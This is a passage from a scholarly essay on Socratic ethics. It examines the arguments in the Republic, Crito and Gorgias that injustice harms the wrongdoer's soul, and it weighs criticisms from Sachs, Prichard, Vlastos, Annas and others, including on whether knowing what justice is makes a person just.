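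The ring doesn't remove every risk, since the queen knows who killed her husband. Glaucon removes the rest by describing a perfectly unjust man who has a reputation for justice and can talk or force his way out if he slips. This man holds office, marries into any family he chooses, wins his lawsuits and helps his friends. He can expect more favour from the gods than a just man, because he can afford better sacrifices. A just man with a reputation for injustice, by contrast, is tortured on the rack. None of the arguments from other people's responses applies to the unjust man, because his neighbours don't know whom to blame, his partners trust him, and he has plenty of friends.

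Glaucon also reports a theory of how justice began. People found that being wronged harmed them more than wronging others benefited them. Those who couldn't wrong others without being wronged themselves therefore agreed not to wrong one another. A man strong enough to wrong others safely would be mad to join this agreement. On this theory, people have a reason to be just because they are vulnerable, and they lose that reason if they stop being vulnerable.

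Socrates classes justice with health and sight, which we want both for themselves and for what they bring. Glaucon says most people class it with exercise and medical treatment, which we put up with for their results. He asks Socrates to ignore rewards and reputation and explain what justice does in the soul of the person who has it, and Socrates accepts. By the tenth book, Socrates thinks he has shown that the soul should act justly whether or not it has the ring. His argument must therefore rely on a harm that the shepherd suffers even while invisible.

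### Injustice as a disease

In the *Crito* (47a–48a), Socrates compares injustice to disease, which can kill a person even if he hides it from everyone. Crito is worried about what people will say, and Socrates replies that an athlete who ignores his trainer and follows the crowd ruins his body. He suggests that we also have something in us that right action improves and wrong action ruins. He doesn't name it here, but in other dialogues he calls it the soul. Crito agrees that life isn't worth living with a ruined body and that this other part is much more important, so life isn't worth living when that part is ruined either.

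Taylor points out that Socrates doesn't argue for his comparison of injustice to disease, and that Thrasymachus could fairly object to this. We can tell that a disease harms people because they are in pain, grow weak or die. If injustice ruins the soul, it should have symptoms that we can recognise without already assuming that injustice is bad for people. The *Crito* doesn't mention any. If a ruined soul is simply an unjust one, Socrates has only repeated that it is bad to be unjust.

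The comparison with the athlete also suggests that some expert could assess the soul as a trainer assesses the body. Socrates says that we should follow the one who knows about right and wrong, "if there is anyone who knows". He doesn't name such a person, so he and Crito have to rely on their own reasoning.

The body example has two problems of its own. Many people with badly damaged bodies find their lives well worth living. And if a ruined body did make life worthless, a just man's life would be worthless too if his body were ruined, so justice would not be enough for living well.

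When Socrates concludes that nobody should ever return a wrong (49c–d), he warns Crito that few people believe this or ever will. He adds that those who believe it have no common ground for discussion with those who don't, and that the two groups are bound to despise each other. Crito has been on Socrates' side for years, so his agreement does little to answer someone who rejects this starting point, such as Glaucon's shepherd.

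### The worst condition of the soul

The arguments in the *Gorgias* ought to be more useful, because Polus does not agree with Socrates at the start. The argument at 474c–475e depends on Polus' admission that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.

1. People call things fair because they are pleasant or beneficial, and foul because they are painful or harmful.
2. So if one thing is fouler than another, it must be more painful, more harmful or both.
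3. Doing wrong is fouler than suffering it.
4. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it.
5. So doing wrong is more harmful.

Callicles thinks that Polus agreed to step 3 only because he was ashamed to say what he thought. Callicles holds that doing wrong is fouler than suffering it only by a convention that weak people invented to restrain strong ones. By nature, he argues, suffering wrong is fouler because it is worse, and whatever is worse is fouler.

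Taylor has an objection that works even if Polus' admission was sincere. Socrates doesn't say *who* has to suffer the pain or harm that makes something foul. In explaining what makes a body beautiful, he mentions the pleasure of the people looking at it, but at step 4 he asks whether wrongdoers feel more pain than their victims. If we count only the wrongdoer's pain or harm throughout, we have no reason to accept step 2, because an act might be foul because of what it does to others. Most people, for example, find a swindler shameful because of what he does to his victims. If we count everybody's pain or harm, step 5 no longer shows that the wrongdoer is worse off.

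The same difficulty affects a more ambitious argument a little later (477a–479e, trans. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1925). A person's money can be in a bad state (poverty), and so can his body (disease) and his soul (injustice, ignorance, cowardice and the like). Polus agrees that the soul's bad states are by far the foulest. They aren't the most painful, since poverty and sickness hurt more, so they must be the most harmful. Socrates calls the extent of the harm "portentous", but he infers it by elimination and doesn't describe it. An unjust soul may seem foul to us simply because it is so dangerous to everyone else.

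Socrates then says that medicine cures disease and the courts cure injustice. The happiest man has no injustice in his soul, the next happiest is rid of it by punishment, and the most wretched keeps it. A criminal who escapes justice is like a patient too frightened of the knife to see a surgeon. Socrates concludes that a man who has done wrong should hurry to court and accuse himself, and that someone who wants to harm an enemy who has stolen gold from another person should help the enemy keep it.

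The farmer had reason not to move the stone because his neighbour might retaliate, so it was good for him if nobody noticed. If punishment cures the soul, however, going unnoticed is bad for him. Socrates can hold both views if he distinguishes a bad neighbour's revenge from the sentence of a just court. But he can't simply add the penalty for theft to the reasons why theft harms the thief, because he thinks the penalty does the thief good.

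### From living well to living justly

In the *Crito* (48b), Socrates asks Crito whether they still hold that living well matters more than merely living, and that living well and living rightly are the same thing. Crito agrees to both, but the second claim needs more discussion. "Living well" can mean that things go well for a person or that he behaves well, and Glaucon's question is whether someone can have the first without the second.

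Socrates makes the same step in the *Gorgias* (507a–c). He argues that a temperate man does what is fitting towards gods and men, so he is pious and just, and he is brave as well. He is therefore completely good and does everything well, and whoever does well is happy. The last step again depends on the double meaning of *eu prattein*, "to do well". In a note, Lamb calls this an "apparent quibble" meant to suggest that happiness really depends on virtue. Lamb may be right about the intent, but the double meaning doesn't show that happiness depends on virtue.

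In the first book of the *Republic* (352d–354a), Socrates gives an argument based on what things are for. The work of a thing is what only it can do, or what it does better than anything else. Only eyes can see, and a pruning knife trims vines better than a dagger does. Each thing also has an excellence that enables it to do its work well. The soul's work is managing, ruling, deliberating and, Socrates adds, living. A soul with its proper excellence will therefore live well, and one without it will live badly. Thrasymachus has already agreed that justice is the soul's excellence. So the just man lives well and is happy, and the unjust man is miserable.

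Thrasymachus agreed that justice is an excellence of the soul after Socrates compared just people to musicians, who don't try to outdo one another, and by now he is agreeing to please Socrates. If he were still arguing, he could say that a soul deliberates well when it is shrewd and steady, and that his unjust man is both. He might also grant that justice is one of the soul's excellences but ask why it is the one that makes a life go well for the person living it.

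When a pruning knife prunes well, the vine grower benefits, not the knife. Thrasymachus maintains that justice is good for someone else, so he could agree that a just soul does its work superbly without granting that the soul benefits. Socrates needs a reason to think that it does, and he gets one only by moving from "living well" in the sense of doing the soul's work well to "living well" in the sense of being happy. He isn't satisfied with the argument himself. At the end of the book, he compares himself to a glutton who snatches at each dish before finishing the last, and says he can hardly know whether a just man is happy until he knows what justice is.

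### What injustice might damage

If wrongdoing harms even the invisible shepherd, we need to know what the harm is. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* distinguishes three views among scholars. Some, including Penner and Reshotko, think that only ignorance and false judgment can injure the soul. Others, including Weiss, think the injury is a break in the soul's order or unity. Brickhouse and Smith take a middle position, that this break comes with ignorance or false belief.

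Reshotko gives the first view a naturalistic form. She suggests that people who hurt others for the sake of some expected gain distort their own picture of human beings and the world. They come to think that harming others benefits them, and that happiness consists of wealth and power. This is a believable account of how a successful swindler might deteriorate over the years, but his understanding gets worse only if his new beliefs are false. If the shepherd really is better off as king, he has learned something true about what benefits him. Reshotko's account therefore explains *how* injustice could harm him only once we have some other reason to think that he hasn't benefited. He also had to believe that the murder would benefit him before he committed it, so at most it confirmed him in a mistake he had already made.

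People who think that injustice divides the soul can appeal to the argument about thieves, where Socrates says (351e–352a) that injustice sets a single man against himself and leaves him unable to act, just as it divides and disables a gang. But the thieves fell out because they wronged *each other*, and a gang that robs only outsiders can be united. By the same comparison, a man who robs only other people need not be in conflict with himself.

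Taylor finds a similar gap in the *Gorgias* (504–505). Socrates says that a boat and a body are good when their parts are properly arranged, and he calls the proper order of the soul justice and temperance. Taylor accepts that a man who pursues every pleasure as it comes will end up with a chaos of conflicting desires. But a Don Juan could order his desires well by making it his chief aim to seduce as many women as possible and not letting scholarship or a quiet home life distract him. His soul would be orderly without being just in the ordinary sense. David Sachs had already made a related objection to the *Republic*.

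Taylor also notices that Socrates compares virtue to medicine when he treats it as knowledge of how to live well, and to health when he treats it as the good condition of the soul. If an unjust man lacks only the knowledge, he might still live well by luck, just as plenty of people stay healthy without knowing any medicine. If he lacks the health, he is certainly badly off, but this is the point Thrasymachus wants Socrates to prove.

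### How much harm one wrong would have to do

Suppose that injustice does damage the soul. We can add a term *s* to the inequality for this damage, which the wrongdoer suffers whether or not anyone finds out. A wrong then fails to pay only if

*p* × *h* + *s* > *g*.

If nobody can tell that the farmer moved the stone, *p* is zero, and moving it leaves him worse off only if *s* is worth more than 100 drachmas to him. If *s* is 150, he loses 50 on average. Socrates needs *s* to be greater than *g* for every wrong, however much it brings in, including the murders that got Archelaus his kingdom.

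The comparison with disease doesn't show that every wrong does such great harm to the wrongdoer. One day without exercise doesn't ruin an athlete, and one small theft might do as little harm to a soul. The soul may well be more important than the body or property, but the slightest damage to it isn't therefore worse than any loss of those. The heart is more important than the hand, yet nobody would give up a hand to spare his heart a little strain.

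Socrates could reply that *g* is zero, because wisdom is the only good and a stolen field doesn't make anyone wiser. Even slight damage to the soul would then outweigh the gain. This is his strongest position, and it applies to the shepherd too. But it doesn't cover wrongs that do make people wiser. A poor student might steal a book he could never afford, learn a great deal from it and become a better judge of how to live. Socrates himself would count that as a good, so we would again have to ask whether the theft harmed the student's soul more than the book helped it.

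Socrates is modest about how much he has proved. He tells Callicles (508e–509a) that reasons of steel and adamant hold his conclusion in place, but then says that he doesn't *know* how the matter stands. He relies on never having met anyone who could deny his conclusion without becoming ridiculous. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* reports Vlastos's view that Socrates has grounds for keeping a belief that has survived this much testing. Surviving those tests is some evidence, but Polus was refuted because he had agreed that doing wrong is fouler than suffering it, and someone else could refuse to agree, as Callicles does. Callicles eventually goes along with Socrates to finish the conversation, then admits (513c) that Socrates seems to be right but that he doesn't quite believe him.

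The derivation of the moral thesis concerned people who *know* that acting justly is always better for them. If Socrates means what he says to Callicles, he lacks this knowledge, so it can't be what made him refuse to arrest Leon.

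## Whether care for one's own soul amounts to justice toward others

Socrates told Callicles he did not know whether a good condition of soul is better for its owner than anything he could gain by spoiling it. If Socrates had known that it is, he would have known that a man holding someone else's gold has every reason to look after his soul. But that would not settle whether looking after his soul will lead the man to return the gold, or whether he would return it out of any concern for its owner.

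### A well-ordered soul and an honest man

David Sachs argued in *A Fallacy in Plato's Republic* (1963) that Plato never shows why a man with a healthy soul would refrain from stealing. In the *Republic*, Thrasymachus and Glaucon use "justice" to mean refraining from acts such as theft, betrayal and adultery. Socrates answers them by describing a soul with three parts: reason, spirit (the source of anger and the love of honour) and appetite. He calls a soul just when reason rules in the interest of the whole, spirit supports reason, and appetite accepts the arrangement. Penner's *Platonic Justice and What We Mean by 'Justice'* sets out the argument as Sachs understood it.

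1. People with well-ordered souls are always happier than people with disordered ones, whatever the disordered ones get away with.
2. So just people are always happier than unjust people.
3. So Thrasymachus is wrong to think that successful wrongdoers are happier than just people.

Step 2 follows from step 1 only if "just" means "having a well-ordered soul", but step 3 answers Thrasymachus only if "just" means "refraining from theft, betrayal and the like". Plato therefore has to show that people with well-ordered souls refrain from such acts, and that people who refrain from them have well-ordered souls.

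Plato's test about the embezzled deposit shows that he believes well-ordered people are honest, and in the sixth book Socrates credits philosophers with the ordinary virtues. But in the passages that *Sachs on the Two Claims* (2005) reprints, Sachs complains that Plato never tries to prove that well-ordered people are honest, a claim Sachs finds implausible. A well-ordered soul is intelligent, brave and self-controlled, but some embezzlers have these qualities too. Sachs thinks we can say at most that someone with such a soul wouldn't commit crimes in a "foolish, unintelligent, cowardly, or uncontrolled way". He also sees no reason to suppose that Plato believed the converse, that honest people have well-ordered souls, although Glaucon had wanted to know what justice does for ordinary honest people.

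Moral intellectualism can do without that last claim. If well-ordered people never steal, then every thief lacks a well-ordered soul, and so lacks the best thing a person can have. The benefit premise is more demanding, because it says that acting justly is better for *everyone*. A timid man with a disordered soul might return a deposit of gold because he fears the courts. If returning it does nothing for his soul, his soul stays disordered and he has lost the gold, so he would have done better to keep it. Socrates begins to answer this at 444c–d, where he says that just actions produce justice in the soul as healthy things produce health in the body. But he doesn't explain how returning a deposit out of fear would make reason rule the soul.

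### Replies to Sachs

Penner denies that Socrates has changed the subject. Greeks before Hippocrates called epilepsy the Sacred Disease, and some thought a spirit had possessed the patient. Parents whose child had a seizure wanted help with whatever the disorder really was, so a doctor who talked about the brain would still have been talking about their child's illness. Similarly, Thrasymachus meant to talk about what justice really is, even if his idea of it was mistaken.

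This defeats the charge that Socrates uses one word for two things, provided Plato is right about what justice is. Penner agrees that Plato owes us at least some initial reason to think so, because most readers think justice is concern for other people, and Penner calls Plato's version "a self-interested psychological state". His comparison also helps Sachs. We accept that the Sacred Disease is a brain disorder because the disorder explains the seizures, so if justice is order in the soul, that order should explain why just people return deposits. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* similarly argues that Socrates must describe something Glaucon and Adeimantus can recognise as justice, and that he would fail if his account required people to torture red-headed children for fun.

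Another reply appeals to what well-ordered people want. In the comments on Michael Pakaluk's blog post *Minding the Gap* (2005), an anonymous reader points out that Thrasymachus' hero steals because he thinks a good life means having more than other people. Someone who thinks it means having a well-ordered soul lacks that reason to steal. A second reader answers that even philosophers need food, and theft is sometimes the easiest way to get it. The first reader's argument removes one motive for theft but doesn't supply a reason not to steal, which the well-ordered person needs if other people's property is to be safe from him.

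Eric Brown replied in a 2004 article, which gave Pakaluk's post its title. He argued that the missing link between a well-ordered soul and justice toward others is the education that Socrates prescribes for the guardians of his ideal city. Stories and music teach them to love fine things and hate shameful ones before they are old enough to understand why, and the lesson stays in the soul like a dye that no washing can remove. Plato may have assumed that nobody acquires a well-ordered soul without an upbringing like this, which also makes people honest.

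Pakaluk asks why a child couldn't learn self-command and also learn to steal whenever it was safe. Brown replies that human nature may not allow it, and that imagining a serene thief doesn't prove one could exist. Pakaluk then describes a philosopher who works in an office to pay for his evening studies. He could transfer a million dollars to himself by typing a code into a ledger, and nobody would ever find out. The company would otherwise give the money to its dissolute chief executive as a bonus, whereas the philosopher would spend it on a lifetime of frugal study. It is hard to see why the theft would require any disorder in his soul.

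Brown answers that someone with a truly well-ordered soul would never think of stealing the money. He admits that this is an "audacious and counter-intuitive" claim about what inner harmony requires, and he sometimes doubts that Plato held it, because Socrates is so nervous about letting even his carefully educated guardians touch money. Still, Brown gives the best explanation of why Plato might not have noticed a gap between inner harmony and justice toward others. Whether the claim is true depends on human psychology, and the example of the philosopher at his ledger gives us some reason to doubt it.

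Even if Brown is right, his reply is awkward for intellectualism. His honest man returns the gold because of attitudes he acquired as a child, long before he knew anything about the good. An adult who missed that upbringing couldn't make up for it simply by learning that justice is in his own interest.

### Interest and duty

Even if a man who looks after his soul will always return the gold, H. A. Prichard (1912), in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, objects to the reason Plato gives him for doing so. Thrasymachus says that justice is someone else's good, and Plato tries to answer him by showing that it benefits the just person. Prichard thinks philosophers have often made this kind of reply when people who find their obligations irksome ask why they should fulfil them. He finds it in Butler, Paley and Mill as well, but he considers Plato the most significant case because he is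 the philosopher we are least willing to accuse of such a mistake.

In Prichard's view, this doesn't answer the question. Suppose we ask why we should keep our engagements when we lose by it. If someone convinces us that we gain by it, that "only makes us want to keep them". We still haven't learned that we *ought* to keep them. Prichard thinks no argument could teach us this, and we don't need one. Once we fully understand a situation, we see directly what we owe, much as we see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. The man with the gold need only notice that the owner entrusted it to him.

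Prichard separates the rightness of an act from its motive, so a man who pays his bills only from fear of the county court has still done what he ought, and so has a man who returns the gold for the sake of his soul. Prichard's objection is therefore compatible with moral intellectualism as a claim about conduct, but it concerns what the man's knowledge contributes. In Santas's derivation, the man knows both that keeping the gold is unjust and that injustice harms him, but he acts only because he wants to avoid the harm. Prichard thinks that anyone who feels he ought to pay a bill is already moved towards paying it. So a man who has no motive to return the gold until he hears about his soul does not feel the obligation, however well he recognizes unjust acts.

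LeBar (1999), in *Virtue Ethics and the Interests of Others*, quotes Thomas Hurka's objection to theories that forbid harming other people because it makes the agent's own life worse. Hurka calls this "the wrong ultimate reason". Robbing someone of his gold is wrong because of what it does to the owner, and an explanation that mentions only the thief's soul leaves the owner out. LeBar distinguishes the concern we should have for friends and family, regardless of its effect on our own welfare, from the respect we owe to anyone simply as a person. Respect matters more to the owner of the gold, since the thief may neither know nor like him.

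### Means, part or whole

Vlastos thinks Prichard misunderstood what it means to do something for the sake of happiness. We take medicine only for its results, but virtue might be more closely related to happiness than medicine is to health. Vlastos distinguishes three views that Greek philosophers held: virtue is a means to happiness, a part of it, or the whole of it. Which view is right matters considerably when justice is expensive, as it is for the man with the gold, or dangerous, as it was for Socrates when he refused to arrest Leon of Salamis.

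Socrates' companion Aristippus, and later Epicurus, valued virtue only as a means to pleasure and freedom from pain. On this view, the man should return the gold if honesty will bring him more pleasure than the gold would, which depends partly on how well he can hide it. Dying for justice makes little sense, because a dead person can't enjoy the results. Socrates should have arrested Leon unless he expected remorse or fear to make the rest of his life worse than no life.

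Aristotle and the later Plato regarded virtue as one part of happiness among others. Vlastos compares it to the slow movement of a Beethoven symphony, which he would play for its own sake if nothing else had survived, but which he also plays as part of the whole. Returning the gold could be part of a good life in the same way. But gold buys comfort and medical care, which may also be parts of a good life, so the man still has to weigh justice against them. Someone in danger of death has a harder decision, since death ends every part of a good life, including the chance to act justly. He might be tempted to arrest Leon in order to stay alive and make up for it over the next twenty years.

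Antisthenes, another friend of Socrates, and after him the Stoics held that virtue is the whole of happiness. If so, the man loses nothing that matters by returning the gold, and Socrates could not have protected his happiness by arresting Leon. This makes the case for justice simple but has strange results where justice is not at stake. Vlastos imagines having to spend a night alone in a house with two beds, one with clean sheets and one in which a drunk has vomited. Sleeping in the filthy bed wouldn't make him any less virtuous, so on this view he has no reason to prefer the clean one. A prisoner in the Gulag would also be as happy as an equally virtuous member of a Cambridge college.

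Vlastos's own account starts from Socrates' rule, in the *Apology* and the *Crito*, of considering only whether an action is just, which Vlastos calls the Sovereignty of Virtue. He contrasts it with the decency of Neoptolemus in Sophocles' *Philoctetes*. Neoptolemus says he would rather fail nobly than win basely, but Odysseus talks him into cheating the crippled Philoctetes of his bow by promising him glory at Troy. Neoptolemus is ashamed and eventually gives the bow back. Someone who lived by Socrates' rule would have refused Odysseus at once.

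The rule would follow if virtue were the whole of happiness, but Vlastos thinks Socrates needs a weaker claim, which he calls the Sufficiency Thesis. According to this thesis, virtue is enough to make a person happy, and nobody is happy without it, but health, money and other goods make a virtuous person slightly happier still. His best evidence is Socrates' remark to Polus that he would rather neither do nor suffer injustice, but would suffer it if he had to choose between them (*Gorgias* 469b–c). If only virtue mattered to his happiness, Socrates would have no reason to mind suffering injustice. When Socrates says in the *Euthydemus* that wisdom is the only good, Vlastos takes him to mean that it is the only thing good *by itself*.

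On this account, the man would lose a little happiness by returning the gold, but he would lose all of it by keeping the gold. Socrates might have been killed for refusing to arrest Leon, but if he had obeyed, his remaining years would have been miserable. The Sufficiency Thesis fits what Socrates says about ordinary goods better than its rival does, but if he accepts it, he can no longer use his easiest argument, that stolen gold is worth nothing to the thief. He has to hold that a single theft damages a man's virtue enough to make him unhappy, and the comparison of injustice with disease did not establish this.

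If virtue is part or all of happiness, an honest man need not think of honesty as a means to something else. Brown argues that if well-being is virtuous activity, anyone who pursues his own well-being is only trying to act virtuously, which is not objectionably egoistic. This is a good answer to someone who suspects Socrates of being mercenary, but it doesn't answer Prichard, who allows that we do some things, such as playing golf, because we like doing them. A man could enjoy being honest in the same way without recognising that he owes honesty to anyone.

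### If morality is prudence

Scott Berman (2014), in *Prudence and morality*, holds that Socrates would reject the contrast Prichard relies on. According to Berman, Socrates thinks morality is identical to prudence, so asking what a man ought to do is the same as asking what is best for him. Berman considers three reasons contemporary philosophers give for distinguishing morality from prudence.

Tyrants seem happy, which suggests that immoral conduct can be prudent. Berman's Socrates replies that no action could harm others and still benefit the agent, "given the way the world is". This is the benefit premise again, at least for acts that harm people. The qualification makes the premise depend on facts that we would have to check, as it does for Reshotko.

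Many philosophers also think that morality must consider intentions. If one man returns the gold out of regard for the owner and another in the hope of a reward, we admire only the first, although both did the same thing. Berman's Socrates answers, much as Reshotko's would, that everyone has the same intentions and only their beliefs differ. Morrison and Ahbel-Rappe doubt that Socrates was a psychological egoist, and anyone who agrees with them will doubt that he could give this answer.

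Kantians doubt that we can discover a function for human beings, as we can for a pruning knife. Without one, it is unclear how there could be a single standard of living well for everybody. Berman has Socrates argue that humans do have a function, and that it is neither arbitrary nor vague and doesn't depend on God. If so, what is good for a person is a matter of fact, and he can be wrong about it. But this wouldn't satisfy a Kantian who shares Prichard's view of duty, because I might learn how to flourish from knowing my function without learning what I owe to other people.

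Berman concludes that, if morality is prudence, when we seem to face a choice between the right action and the profitable one, we are really weighing our own short-term benefit against our long-term benefit. This is quite plausible for the man who wants the gold tonight and knows that he will regret it next year. It is less plausible for a dying man who could clear an innocent person's name by confessing to a crime of his own. He has almost no long term left to consider, yet he may still feel torn. This seems to be because the confession would help someone else but shame him.

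If morality and prudence are identical, either self-interest or concern for others could in principle come first. Concern for others might be part of self-interest, because nothing would count as good for me unless it were also good for the people I affect. But Berman's Socrates gives everyone the same intention, so the honest man differs from the thief only in being better informed. If the facts are as Berman says, the owner can count on the honest man to treat him well, but he can't conclude that the honest man cares about him. People who deal with Kraut's benign egoist are in the same position.

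### Annas on the charge of egoism

Julia Annas, in *Virtue Ethics and the Charge of Egoism*, defends theories in which virtue benefits the virtuous person, and gives others a larger role than Berman does. She defines egoism as the view that my own good justifies what I do, where that good is "distinct from, and potentially in conflict with, the good of others". A virtue such as fairness is a disposition to give people what is due to them, sometimes at a cost to oneself. Someone who returns the gold for the sake of his own flourishing therefore isn't exercising fairness, even though he does what a fair person would do.

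Hurka replies that such a theory still traces all our reasons to our own flourishing. He argues that anyone who believes it and acts on it will be self-indulgent, so the theory has to require people not to think about it. Annas thinks Hurka has assumed that aiming at one's own flourishing is egoistic. She argues that if I flourish by being fair and generous, then aiming at flourishing means aiming to live fairly and generously, and I attend to other people as much as to myself. She compares the virtuous person to an expert in a skill. A learner needs to think about why virtue is worth having, but these thoughts gradually drop out of his deliberation as he improves. An expert can recover them to explain virtue to a learner, and they don't conflict with what he does.

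Annas doesn't extend this defence to Epicurus. Pleasure is a state of oneself, and one can aim to produce it in ways that harm others. Her argument works for Socrates only if he considered virtue part or all of happiness. If he thought of it as a craft that produces happiness, as Irwin and Reshotko believe, he is closer to Epicurus.

The defence also changes what Socrates can hope to prove. Annas agrees that fairness is a poor way to get rich or find a trophy spouse. She thinks that if we define flourishing independently of virtue, we will never show that virtue reliably produces it. Flourishing means only that one's life as a whole goes well, and people disagree about what that involves. Hooker imagines two people, Upright and Unscrupulous, who both lead wretched lives. If Unscrupulous had missed something by lacking virtue, we should feel sorrier for him, but Hooker thinks we would not.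 Annas asks who "we" are, since upright and unscrupulous judges will give different answers. She seems right about how such disputes go. But Polus would say that on his own view of happiness Archelaus has everything, and Annas gives Socrates no common ground from which to correct Polus.

Gardiner, in *Aristotle, egoism and the virtuous person's point of view*, finds the same difficulty in egoistic readings of Aristotle that make virtue part of a person's interests. A defender can say that only virtuous people can see where their interests lie, because becoming virtuous has changed their view of them. But a rival could accept this and still deny that interests justify the virtuous life. Perhaps a good man sees that he owes the gold to its owner, and has also come to regard paying his debts as good for himself. Gardiner thinks this view, which appeals directly to moral reasons, is simpler and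 more plausible. If he is right, the man's improved idea of his own good comes from his respect for the owner's claim, and Socrates has the order of explanation backwards when he tries to win Polus over to justice by telling him what it will do for his soul.

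## Whether knowing what justice is makes a person just

Socrates has one argument for just conduct that doesn't mention the just person's own good. In Plato's *Gorgias* (460a–c), he puts it to Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric. Gorgias has compared rhetoric to boxing. He says that if a trained boxer beats his father, we should blame the boxer and not his trainer, and that we likewise shouldn't banish a teacher of rhetoric because a pupil uses it unjustly. But he also says that he will teach a pupil what is just if the pupil doesn't already know. Socrates thinks this admission rules out the comparison with boxing, and he argues as follows.

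1. A man who has learned building is a builder, a man who has learned music is a musician, and a man who has learned medicine is a doctor.
2. In the same way, a man who has learned what is just is just.
3. A just man does what is just.
4. He must also wish to do it, so he will never wish to act unjustly.

Socrates argues that Gorgias' pupils could not want to misuse rhetoric, because they have learned what is just. By the same argument, a man who has learned what justice is will return a deposit of gold, even if he has no opinion about whether returning it is better for him. In Santas's derivation, he must also know that it is better for him.

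### Builders who don't build

In step 1, a builder is someone who knows how to build. He is still a builder if he retires, or if he deliberately gives a client he hates a weak roof beam. If "just" has the same sense in step 2, a just man is someone who can recognise just acts and knows how to perform them. In step 3, however, he actually performs them. The comparison with builders doesn't support that step, because a person can have a skill and misuse it, as a lawyer may use his knowledge of the law to cheat on his taxes.

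Plato knew that the same skill can be used for good or harm. In the *Republic* (333c–334b), Polemarchus says that justice is useful for keeping deposited money safe. Socrates replies that whoever is best at guarding against a disease is also best at secretly causing it, so a just man who is clever at guarding money must also be clever at stealing it. In the *Hippias Minor*, similar reasoning leads Socrates to conclude, with obvious discomfort, that only a good man could do wrong on purpose. These results are absurd, and Plato may have meant them to show that justice isn't an ordinary skill. If so, step 2 can't rely on the analogy with builders and musicians.

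Polus makes the simpler complaint that Gorgias was ashamed to admit he doesn't teach justice, and that Socrates took advantage of his shame. If Polus is right, the argument shows only that a respectable teacher of rhetoric can't say everything Gorgias wants to say. This would fit Weiss's reading of the paradoxes.

Socrates still accepts the conclusion much later, when he tells Callicles (508c) that Gorgias' admission was true and that anyone who is going to be an orator in the right way must be just and know what is just. Shaw (2011), in *Socrates and the True Political Craft*, connects both passages with what Socrates calls true rhetoric, which aims to improve its hearers rather than please them. So Socrates probably believes that a true orator never wishes to do wrong. But he may not believe that knowledge alone explains this, since at 508c he lists being just and knowing what is just as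 if they were two requirements.

Socrates uses a similar argument against the sophists at 519c–d. They claim to teach virtue, but then complain that their pupils cheat them of their fees. He finds this ridiculous, because pupils who had acquired justice wouldn't cheat anyone. His argument assumes that the lessons would have made the pupils just, and not merely taught them what justice is.

A defender could fill the gap before step 3 with the prudential thesis, the benefit premise, and the claim that a man who has properly learned what is just has learned that it benefits him. The argument then works, but only as a shortened version of Santas's derivation. Gorgias has not agreed to any of these premises at 460.

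### Aristotle's report

The best evidence that Socrates held step 2 is Aristotle's report in the *Eudemian Ethics* (trans. Anthony Kenny, 2011) at 1216b. Aristotle says that Socrates identified each virtue with a kind of knowledge, and inferred that nobody can know what justice is without being just, as we become geometers and architects as soon as we have learned geometry and architecture. Aristotle thinks this is why Socrates used to ask what virtue is and not how people come to have it. The architect closely resembles the builder in the *Gorgias*, so Aristotle may only be summarising Plato, but he clearly took the idea to be a serious doctrine and not a trick played on Gorgias.

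He also thought it was wrong. In geometry or astronomy, he says, there is nothing to achieve beyond knowing the subject, and any practical use is incidental. Medicine is different because it aims at health, which is distinct from medicine itself. We want to be brave and not merely to know what courage is, just as we want to be healthy and not merely to know what health is. So knowing how virtue comes about is more valuable than knowing what it is.

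This objection goes further than the one about the retired builder, who has a skill and chooses not to use it. Aristotle's comparison suggests a doctor who is ill even though he knows what health is and how to restore it. Someone could similarly know what justice is, and even how people become just, without being just.

Socrates might answer that justice is the knowledge itself in use, rather than a product of knowledge in the way that health is a product of medicine. Aristotle draws the distinction Socrates would need a few pages later (1219a), where he says that the work of housebuilding is a house, whereas the work of sight is seeing and the work of mathematics is understanding. But people can have sight without using it, and they might likewise know what justice is without using that knowledge. Aristotle also observes that good men are no better than bad ones while they are asleep, because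 the soul is then idle. A sleeping man may well be just, but if he wakes up and keeps somebody else's gold, he isn't, however much he knows. We can call a man a builder though he hasn't built anything for years, but we can't call a man just if he regularly has the chance to act justly and declines it.

### What a craft serves

Step 3 might be more plausible if knowing what justice is meant knowing how to benefit other people. In *Republic* I (341c–342e), Socrates argues that every craft serves what it works on, not the craftsman. Thrasymachus has defined justice as the advantage of the stronger, meaning whoever rules. When Socrates points out that rulers make mistakes about their own advantage, Thrasymachus replies that, strictly speaking, no craftsman makes mistakes, because a doctor who gets a case wrong is not acting as a doctor at that moment.

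Socrates accepts Thrasymachus's strict way of speaking and uses it against him. He asks whether a doctor in the strict sense earns fees or heals the sick, and Thrasymachus chooses the second. People invented medicine because the body has defects. Medicine itself has no defects, so it has no advantage of its own to pursue and serves only the body's. Likewise, horsemanship serves the good of horses. Each craft also rules over what it works on, so it serves the advantage of the weaker party. A ruler in the strict sense therefore seeks the advantage of his subjects.

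Thrasymachus objects that shepherds fatten their flocks for their masters' profit and their own. Socrates answers that a shepherd who thinks about dinner or the market price is acting as a diner or a dealer, not as a shepherd. This is a fair reply to Thrasymachus, who himself introduced the strict sense of "ruler". But it doesn't protect the sheep, because a man who plans to eat them has a strong reason to learn what is good for them. Likewise, if a ruler takes a subject's field, the subject has lost it even if we say that the ruler wasn't acting as a ruler.

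The argument also doesn't show that a craft must work on someone else. Doctors may need to treat their own bodies, and if justice is the craft of looking after the soul, it may serve the just person's own soul. In *The Analogy Between Virtue and Crafts in Plato's Early Dialogues*, Tankha (1990) argues that every craft needs its own subject, and that virtue's subject is the self because no ordinary subject fits it. Virtue is therefore self-knowledge, which people acquire through philosophy. Tankha thinks this explains both why nobody can misuse virtue and why only virtue can be the basis for benefiting others.

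The first of these claims is attractive if "misuse" means using the knowledge to damage one's own soul, because nobody who understood the damage would choose it. But on that reading, the claim restates the prudential thesis. A man might also use what he knows about himself to hurt other people. A swindler who knows that he is charming and never feels guilty is better equipped to cheat people than one who doesn't know this about himself. To rule him out, Tankha has to say that he lacks real knowledge of himself, perhaps because he hasn't noticed what swindling does to him, and that answer relies on the benefit premise.

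### The just man harms nobody

In *Republic* 335b–e, Polemarchus holds that it is just to benefit friends who are good and to harm enemies who are bad. Socrates gets him to agree that harming a man makes him more unjust, the premise Reshotko borrowed for her argument about theft. Socrates then points out that musicians don't use music to make people unmusical, and heat doesn't make things cold. He concludes that a just man likewise can't use justice to make people unjust, and so never harms anyone.

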